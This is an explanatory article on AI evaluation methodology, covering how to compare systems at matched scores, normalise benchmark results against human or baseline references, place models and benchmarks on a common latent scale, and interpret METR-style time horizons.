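# Comparing AI systems at matched levels of task performance

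## Why equal scores and unequal scores can both mislead

Researchers can study how AI systems differ by comparing them at matched performance. They hold two or more systems at the same score on a set of tasks, or adjust statistically for differences in score, and then compare how much computing or practice each system needed, how well each does on new tasks, or how each works inside. The method belongs to AI evaluation, the field that tests what AI systems can do, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. A "system" here is whatever takes the test, usually a trained model together with its tools, instructions and computing budget, since changing any of these can change the score.

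Suppose two systems each answer 80% of the questions on a mathematics test correctly, but their developers trained system A on a vast number of similar questions and system B on very few. The systems may not be equally good at mathematics, despite their equal scores. Unequal scores can also make equally able systems look different, because a system may do badly for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

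### Performance and capability

Performance is how many of a given set of tasks a system solved under given conditions. Capability is a property of the system, inferred from its performance. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains the difference with mazes. A performance-oriented evaluation reports the share of the test's mazes that an agent solved. A capability-oriented evaluation is meant to estimate a property of the agent, such as the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. If the evaluator swaps in bigger mazes, the share will probably fall, but the estimate should stay the same.

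That second kind of figure is harder to get, because the evaluator has to know what makes a maze hard and how difficulty affects success. Without this knowledge, a percentage is hard to interpret. If one system scores 80% and another 50%, the first is probably better, but Burden points out that the tasks may have been trivially easy, in which case neither system is much good. Two test-takers who both score 99% may also differ in capability if the test doesn't distinguish well between high performers.

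Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, which most evaluators leave unstated. The usual unstated theory is classical test theory, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus an error that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. In practice, this means averaging over all questions with equal weight. Item response theory, the main alternative, models the chance of a right answer as depending on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Jo and Wilson applied both theories to the same answers from seven open-source language models. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task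 because the word-category questions were harder.

They also doubt that an AI system's errors are random in the way the theory requires. Their more realistic version for a single question is

φ = θ + s + r + g + ε

where s is the shift due to the question's wording, r the shift due to settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and g the shift due to the surroundings, such as standing instructions. If an evaluator runs the whole test with one group of settings, r and g push many answers in the same direction, and more questions will not average them away.

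### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparing people with machines requires the same distinction.

Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may be due to poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, so they did have some grasp of gravity, which their poor hand control had hidden. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised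 a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more credible that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the same rule to AI: a failed test does not by itself show that the capability is missing. A recent example comes from the benchmark described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores better by using fewer moves. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two versions of the software that connects a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the version that carried forward only the notes it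 chose to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the version that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making that point, but ARC Prize's own runs make it harder to dismiss. Still, the 62.7% score is not simply a mistake. ARC Prize keeps the plainer version because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because what a model chooses to write down is part of what ARC Prize wants to test. If "system" includes the memory features, the two scores come from different systems that share one model, and they measure different things.

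### Floors and ceilings

Equal scores are almost no evidence of equal capability when a test is much too easy or much too hard for everyone taking it. A twelve-year-old and a professor of mathematics will probably both get ten out of ten on single-digit sums. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top because the test is so easy. A twelve-year-old and an eight-year-old given ten research problems will both get none right, which is a floor effect.

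In March 2026 every frontier AI system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve all of the games, so the benchmark could separate people from AI systems but could hardly separate one system from another. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored near the top. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, with more or less computation before each answer. The six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the plainer software, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the software that keeps the model's reasoning. Effort may matter less once the model keeps its reasoning, or the games may now be too easy to show the difference. The costs did differ. The run with no extra reasoning cost about $23,500 and the run at maximum effort cost $17,300, though their scores were within two points.

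A benchmark can also work well for weak models and badly for strong ones. *SimGuide* (2026) compares several ways of telling a planning agent about its user's preferences. All five planned contrasts between these methods were statistically clear on Llama 3.3 70B. Three were clear on GPT-4o, and only two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, since most of Claude's plans already had perfect scores in most conditions.

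How common is this? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high "saturation" in 29. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, and compute

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart, and close to 0 when they are well separated. However, the count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, their formula uses 100 questions and gives an index of 0.70, just inside the "high" band. With all 10,000 questions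 in the formula, the same gap is about six standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When they tested the full number of questions themselves, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the ranking deserves more trust than the count of 29, or "nearly half".

The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are to one another, so five models that all fail at about the same rate would get a high value too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and warn against reading it as mastery of the task.

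### What kind of number a score is

Even when scores are far from a test's minimum and maximum, it can still be unclear what the numbers mean. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry. His classification is still widely used, and three of its types matter here.

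An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a mineral rated 8 is harder than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as hard. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

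The percentage of questions a system answers correctly is a ratio scale for the number of questions solved, since 80 is twice 40, but it is at best an ordinal scale for capability, which means it can rank systems but can't show how far apart they are. On a test with 50 easy questions, 40 middling ones and 10 very hard ones, going from 50% to 60% may take a small improvement, and going from 90% to 100% an enormous one. Twice the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean twice the capability, and an average over several benchmarks adds up capability differences of unknown size.

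Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal and warned that averages on such scales are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. He still allowed them because they often gave useful results. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his scheme as a guide to analysis. One can agree with them about which statistics to permit and still worry about what a number means, even on a purpose-built scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models and benchmarks on a common scale, but acknowledges that it is unclear what a "capabilities score" of 3 means.

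Matching avoids part of this problem. Two systems with the same total on the same test remain tied however the totals are rescaled, so researchers don't need to know how large the steps between scores are. They can then compare dollars, hours or numbers of practice questions, which do have a true zero. But if the two systems solved different questions, giving some questions more weight can break the tie.

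### Three meanings of "internal capability"

Nobody observes internal capability directly, and researchers use the phrase, or close relatives of it, for at least three things.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent, monotonic property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks. "Latent" means that evaluators have to infer it, using the system's pattern of successes and failures on tasks of known difficulty. "Monotonic" means that having more of it never makes success less likely.

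Another is how efficiently a system reaches a score. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving skill at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that skill grows. A conventional program that solves equations may have a high S(t), but its S′(t) is zero because it doesn't improve over time. Wang thinks the rate is closer to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation likewise defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

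Systems with equal scores can also differ in internal organisation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small neural networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so that each network draws one picture. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search. The researchers trained another conventionally, adjusting its connections step by step to reduce its error. Both drew the same picture of a skull. Because the picture shows a network's output for every possible input, no test of outputs could distinguish the two. But in the conventionally trained network, parts of what should have been one concept were scattered and tangled up with other concepts, while the evolved network was far more orderly. When the researchers varied the connections, the evolved network was also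 much better at changing one feature of the picture in a meaningful way. These are toy networks, and it remains a hypothesis that large language models have the same disorder.

The three senses of "internal capability" need not go together. A system can have great latent ability but take enormous resources to build, and a tidy internal structure doesn't guarantee ability or speed. A claim that one system has more internal capability than another is therefore incomplete until whoever makes it says which sense they mean.

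### The procedure, with two systems at 80%

A full comparison at matched performance has six steps. Researchers first normalise the raw scores, which means rescaling them so that results from different tasks are comparable. They then choose the tasks for the comparison, prepare the systems in the same way, bring them to the same score, and compare something other than the score. Finally, they check whether the result holds under other conditions.

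For systems A and B, rescaling means comparing their 80% scores with what a guesser and a skilled human would get. If good mathematicians score 82% because some of the answer keys are wrong, the test leaves almost no room to score higher than either system.

The choice of tasks matters more here, because A has practised on similar questions. Benchmark scores can partly reflect memorised answers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but practice can inflate a score even without memorising. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this for up to millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that frontier models did get such dense practice, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence it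 cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. For A and B, the remedy is to include questions unlike those that either system has practised.

Equal preparation means the same tools, time and instructions, and possibly the same practice. If B gets as much practice as A had, its score may rise to 95% and no longer match A's. The researchers could restore the match by training fresh copies of both and stopping each when it reaches 80%.

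Suppose systems A and B both score 80% on a task, A after 100,000 practice questions and B after 500. B appears to be the faster learner if both began at about the same level. But if B started at 78%, it learned very little, which is why Wang insists that a final score alone gives no information about the rate of learning. Testing both systems on an unfamiliar kind of problem provides separate evidence. If A falls to 55% while B stays near 80%, A's original score probably owed much to familiarity. If both stay near 80%, A's practice gave it a skill that carries over, and the systems differ in how much practice they needed to acquire it.

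To check other conditions, the researchers might repeat the new questions without a calculator. If B then drops to 55% as well, its advantage depended on the calculator, and the researchers should say so in their report.

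## Rescaling scores against a human, a baseline or the best known result

The simplest way to normalise a score is to work out how far it lies along the way from chance to some reference:

normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

"Random" is the score a system would get by guessing, and the reference is often a person's score. Suppose the mathematics test on which systems A and B both scored 80% is multiple choice with four options, so guessing yields 25%, and good mathematicians score 82%. A and B then each get a rescaled score of (80 − 25)/(82 − 25), or about 96%. A third system with a raw score of 40% gets only 26%, because guessing could account for most of its right answers.

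The formula became popular in AI through Atari video games, which score points on very different scales. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the average scores of random play and a professional human player for each game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses their figures. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the professional earns 30.5. In Private Eye, the figures are 24.9 and 69,571.3, so a raw average over the two games would depend almost entirely on Private Eye. After normalisation, a score of 100 points becomes 341% in Breakout and 0.1% in Private Eye.

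An average of these percentages can still mislead. An agent that scores 3,000% on one game and 10% on each of 25 others averages 125%, which looks superhuman even though the agent is far worse than the professional at all but one game.

Scores can also be normalised against the best known result, which is easy to look up, but every new record lowers every other system's normalised score. The score of an optimal policy (the best possible way of playing) would never change, but for most tasks nobody knows it. A percentile among other systems needs no reference score, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores are, and it changes with every new release.

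When lower values are better, as with costs or moves, evaluators invert the ratio. *ARC-AGI-3* divides the human's number of moves by the AI system's and squares the result, so a system that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25% rather than 50%. The benchmark also caps the score for each level of a game so that one unusual shortcut can't outweigh the other levels.

### How the reference weights the tasks

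The choice of reference also determines how much each task counts. In a sum of normalised scores, one raw point adds 1/(reference − random), so a point in Breakout counts about 2,400 times as much as a point in Private Eye. Some such correction is necessary, but its size depends on how the professional happened to play. If the professional had beaten random play by twice as much at Breakout, the game would have counted half as much for every later agent.

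The choice of reference score can reverse a ranking. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned computer engineers against taking ordinary averages of normalised results for this reason. Suppose system A scores 10 on one task and 40 on another, and system B scores 20 on both. If each score is divided by A's score on the same task, B has the higher average, 1.25 to 1, but if each is divided by B's score, A leads by the same margin.

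| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average after dividing by A's scores | Average after dividing by B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 1.25 | 1 |

Suppose system A scores 10 on task 1 and 40 on task 2, while system B scores 20 on both. Each system has the higher average rescaled score when the other is the reference. Dividing by A's scores makes a point on task 1 worth four times a point on task 2, which favours B because B scores higher on task 1. Dividing by B's scores makes a point worth the same on both tasks, which favours A because A has more points in total, 50 to 40.

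Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. B's ratios to A are 2 and 0.5, so their geometric mean is 1 and the systems tie. They also tie with B as the reference, because a new reference multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor and so can't change the ranking. Whether A and B count as matched can therefore depend on the type of average, since the arithmetic mean puts them 25% apart with either one as the reference.

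Comparing systems by the geometric mean of their scores keeps the choice of reference score from affecting the ranking, but subtracting a random score can still change it. Suppose system A scores 10 and 40 on two tasks and system B scores 20 on both, so their geometric means are equal. If random play earns 5 points on each task, A beats it by 5 and 35 points and B by 15 and 15. The geometric means of these margins are 13.2 for A and 15 for B, which puts B ahead.

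### What the geometric mean costs

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith argued that a computer should be judged by the total time it takes to do the work. In Smith's example, one computer needs 1,001 seconds for two programs and another needs 110. The first is ten times faster on one program and ten times slower on the other, so their geometric means are equal. Smith also reworked a table from Fleming and Wallace and found that the processor with the longest weighted total time ranked fastest by geometric mean. Smith's remedy was to add up the times before dividing by a reference.

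That works for seconds, because seconds spent on one program add to seconds spent on another, but points in Breakout and Private Eye don't add up this way. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the choice of mean should depend on which changes matter. If equal percentage changes matter equally on every task, the geometric mean is right. If absolute changes matter, as when someone is waiting for a series of programs to finish, the arithmetic mean is right for times and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is right for speeds. This seems correct, and it means that anyone who uses the geometric mean for capability has to accept that going from 1% to 2% of the human score counts as much as going from 40% to 80%.

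Dividing by the average across systems is often reasonable for costs. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) compares what language models cost to run on games whose costs differ by orders of magnitude. It divides each model's cost on a game by the average cost of all models on that game, then takes the geometric mean across games. A model that is twice as expensive as average on every game gets an index of 2.

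Unlike costs, scores are often zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however well the system did elsewhere. *PRISM* (2025), which rates financial search systems on speed, cost and quality, treats this as an advantage, since a system that does very badly on one measure shouldn't be able to make up for it on the others. Negative scores, which an agent gets by playing worse than random, are a bigger problem, because the geometric mean is only meaningful for positive numbers.

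*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI models with 106 people on 100 short computer games and set the median human score on each game to 100. Because a single zero would make a geometric mean zero, the paper raised every score below 1 to 1 before averaging. The best model, GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, got 8.26. The models scored below 1 on 30 to 40% of the games, so their means depend heavily on the choice of floor. For example, if a model with a mean of 8.26 scored zero on 35 of the 100 games, lowering the floor from 1 to 0.1 would cut its mean to 3.7.

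### Two designs without a human player

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world with a vast number of games, including hide and seek. The best achievable score can differ between games by an order of magnitude or more, and nobody knows the optimal policy for each.

One study rescaled scores against the best mixture of the agents trained so far, where a mixture picks among agents with fixed probabilities. For each goal, it divided an agent's score against the least favourable co-players in the pool by the best score that any mixture can secure against such co-players. This best score is called the value of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The divisor rises as training produces better agents. An agent's rescaled score of 0.4 on a goal drops to 0.2 if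 new agents double the best score, so results from different stages of training are comparable only after recomputing them with the same pool.

Stooke and colleagues also avoid averaging. They sort an agent's normalised scores from worst to best and report the percentiles from 0 (its worst game) to 50 (its median game). One agent is better than another only if it does at least as well at all 51 points and strictly better at one or more. Suppose agent P scores 0.3 on every game, while agent Q scores 1 on 40% of games and 0 on the rest. Q has the higher average, but P is better by this rule because Q scores 0 at every percentile up to the median. If Q instead scores 1 on 60% of games, neither agent is better, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

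Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, use methods by human researchers as the reference. Their benchmark has 140 tasks in which an AI agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system. Each task comes with at least three strong human methods and at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each metric the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5, which leaves room at the top for new discoveries. For a metric with a known maximum, such as accuracy, the score is

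s = ((x − worst) / (maximum − worst))^γ

where x is the agent's result and γ is whatever exponent puts the best human method at exactly 0.5. If the worst method reaches 60% accuracy and the best 90%, γ is about 2.4. Going from 60% to 75% then earns 0.09, while going from 90% to 95% earns 0.22. The references thus decide how much each part of the scale counts within a single task, as well as how much each task counts. Metrics without a maximum get a curve that levels off towards 1. On that curve, an agent that beats the worst method by twice as much as the best method does gets 0.8.

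Lyu and colleagues take arithmetic means within a setting, geometric means across settings, and arithmetic means again across tasks and research areas. They use the geometric mean so that a method can't make up for failure in one setting with success in another. But a method scores zero in a setting when it matches the weakest of several strong human methods, which is hardly a failure, and a single zero reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

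The best human methods average 42.6 out of 100, below the scale's midpoint of 50, mainly because different methods win on different metrics and settings. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five models that attempted all 140 tasks, averaged 36.0. It therefore fell about 7 points short of the human methods, though it was 14 points below the midpoint. It scored higher than the human methods in two of the twelve areas, robotics and optimisation.

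### Which humans, and on which tasks

"Human level" varies from one benchmark to the next, so the same system could be above one human reference and below another. The Atari figures come from a professional. For *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and the reference for each level is the upper-median player among those who finished it, such as the third of five. Ying and colleagues recruited people online and gave them two minutes per game. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning.

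How an AI system scores relative to humans also depends on the tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of PhD-level science questions on which leading models scored 85 to 88% and experts about 70%. It also cites a 2025 test of AI agents in which the best systems reached 50 to 70% of human performance.

Their proposal is to replace the single human average with the share of the world's population that would succeed at each level of difficulty. They start from ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model rates each question on each scale from 0 to 5 or more, following written rubrics. (Item response models instead infer difficulty from people's or systems' answers.) If p is the share of the world's people who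 would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question.

None of the available tests sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues had to estimate p. They collected questions with known success rates from five sources: the school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public reasoning tests of ICAR, a timed reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 British and American residents had answered. They then gave language models each question, its success rate and a description of the test-takers, and had the models estimate the success rate for the whole world, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health.

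To check the method, the researchers gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country's pupils, and asked them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test, which was already known. On ICAR, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's rate was used without adjustment. On TIMSS, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 without adjustment, and their estimates correlated less well with the true rates (0.53 to 0.71) than the unadjusted rates did (0.83). The comparison is rough, because the unadjusted figures are averages over subgroups while the models' figures pool all their estimates. Still, the adjustment seems to have made the TIMSS estimates worse on balance. It worked far better for some countries than for others, with a correlation of about 0.59 in a group that included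 the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea and Egypt.

Even the good result on ICAR only shows that the models can extrapolate from part of a sample to the whole sample. Extrapolating to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and Romero and colleagues have no data to check it. Their reference population also includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so "human level" may be easier to reach on their scale than on one based on healthy, educated adults.

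They also tested whether a level means the same thing on every scale. For each scale, they took the questions on which that demand was highest and compared the rated levels with the estimated difficulty. From this they fitted a base, the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each level. ADeLe had assumed a base of 10 for every scale. The fitted base was about 32 for volume (roughly, how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going up two levels therefore divides the share of people who succeed by about 1,000 for volume, but only by 1.6 for spatial reasoning, so a system that reaches level 3 on both scales is at a different point in the human range on each. The exact bases are uncertain because each fit rests on at most five averages, and the fit for social reasoning had a negative slope, which would mean that questions rated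 more demanding were easier. But the spread from 1.3 to 32 is probably too wide to be noise alone.

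## Estimating capability and task difficulty on one scale

Rescaled scores can only be used to compare systems tested on the same benchmarks, and AI systems often aren't. Developers stop reporting an old benchmark once every new model gets nearly all of it right, and few people run an old model on a new benchmark where it would score close to zero. Researchers can still compare these systems on a latent scale, by estimating the capability of every system and the difficulty of every benchmark together from whatever scores exist. The statistical method comes from item response theory, which test designers have long used to compare people who took different versions of an exam.

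### How shared models link the benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, predicts every score with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets σ(0), or 50%. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination. A model half a unit above the difficulty should score 62% if α is 1, and 88% if α is 4. The slope depends on the mix of questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope.

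Suppose α is 1 on two benchmarks. System X scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0. Since σ(1) is 0.73, X has a capability of 1. System Y scores 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 3. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, Y's capability is one unit below that difficulty, or 2. Y is more capable than X despite its lower score. If they swapped tests, Y should score 88% on the easier benchmark and X should score 12% on the harder one.

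This only works if the second benchmark is 3 units harder, and the evidence for that has to come from systems tested on both. If a third system scores 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one, its capability is 1.5 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.5 units below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. With real data, each system implies a slightly different gap, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones overall.

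Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks to increase the overlap among the rest. Many of the scores came from outside sources that had not given every model the same supporting software, so part of a model's estimated capability may come from better supporting software.

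The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D doesn't change the predictions, because the differences stay the same. Doubling every C and D while halving every α doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 then means a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande, and a capability of 1 means 73%. Using a different benchmark would change the zero and unit but not the predictions, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

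On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting differences in scores as "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. The best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, although the scores were estimated without using release dates.

The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable, and probably too high. With a slope of 1, a model 5 units below a benchmark should score 0.7%, and one 7 units below should score 0.1%. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores barely distinguish a very hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. The common scale therefore has the same floor effect as individual tests at its top end, where the newest models are.

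### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The index uses different units, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The change of units alone raised GPT-5's score from about 2.7 to 150. Ratios of scores are therefore not meaningful, and these two scores do not show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

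The index also has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, which can rank the same models in a different order. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

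A lead of two points is about 0.08 of an original unit. This estimate comes from the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which was 0.7 to 0.8 original units, depending on the version of Claude, and is now 20 points. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, a lead of that size would put two models that score around 50% about two percentage points apart. The conversion is rough because Epoch has refitted the scale with new data, but it suggests treating Astra and Fable 5.1 as nearly matched overall.

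A high place on the index also doesn't mean a model is good enough for any particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which were at the top of the index.

### Time horizons: fixing the success rate instead of the test

Most comparisons fix the tasks and measure how often each system succeeds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead fixes the success rate, usually at 50%, and measures how difficult tasks can get before a system's success falls to that rate. This compares systems at the same level of performance by the difficulty they can handle. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled human, and the resulting figure is the system's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete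 Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then try each task several times, and METR fits a curve for each agent:

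P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same formula as before, with log h replacing capability and log t replacing difficulty. But difficulty now comes from timing the task instead of from the AI systems' own scores. This puts h in minutes or hours, so defining its unit doesn't require fixing a benchmark as a reference point.

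A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two systems with equal horizons could therefore succeed on quite different tasks.

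*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest figures, published in November. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the harder tasks because its old set had too few long ones, and it had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

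### Why the choice of 50% matters

A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, so METR also reports the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. In a March 2026 check of its modelling assumptions, METR gives the general formula for a success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the factor in brackets is 1/4. How far the horizon shrinks therefore depends on the slope, and the system with the longer horizon at 50% can have the shorter one at 80%. Suppose system A has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length, while system B has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1.5. (The slope per doubling is β times 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.) The log-odds of an 80% success rate are 1.39, so to reach that rate, A needs tasks that are shorter by 1.39/0.5, or 2.8 doublings, while B needs tasks that are shorter by only 0.9 doublings.

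| | Slope per doubling | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 68% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| B | 1.5 | 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.1 hours |

A looks twice as good as B at a 50% success rate, the two are matched at 68%, and B is ahead at every higher rate. The 50% figure is probably the relevant one if failures are easy to spot and the agent can try again, but it isn't if someone has to rely on the first attempt.

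Real systems may not differ in slope this much. METR compared its usual method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with one that fits a common slope for all models. It left out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted both versions to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The common slope predicted better. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a common slope did better, on 11 of 12 measures. With a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the models rank the same on both. The true slopes may still differ, since there may be too few tasks to estimate each model's slope accurately. But these results are reason to be suspicious when two models are reported to swap ranks between 50% and 80%.

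Horizon estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

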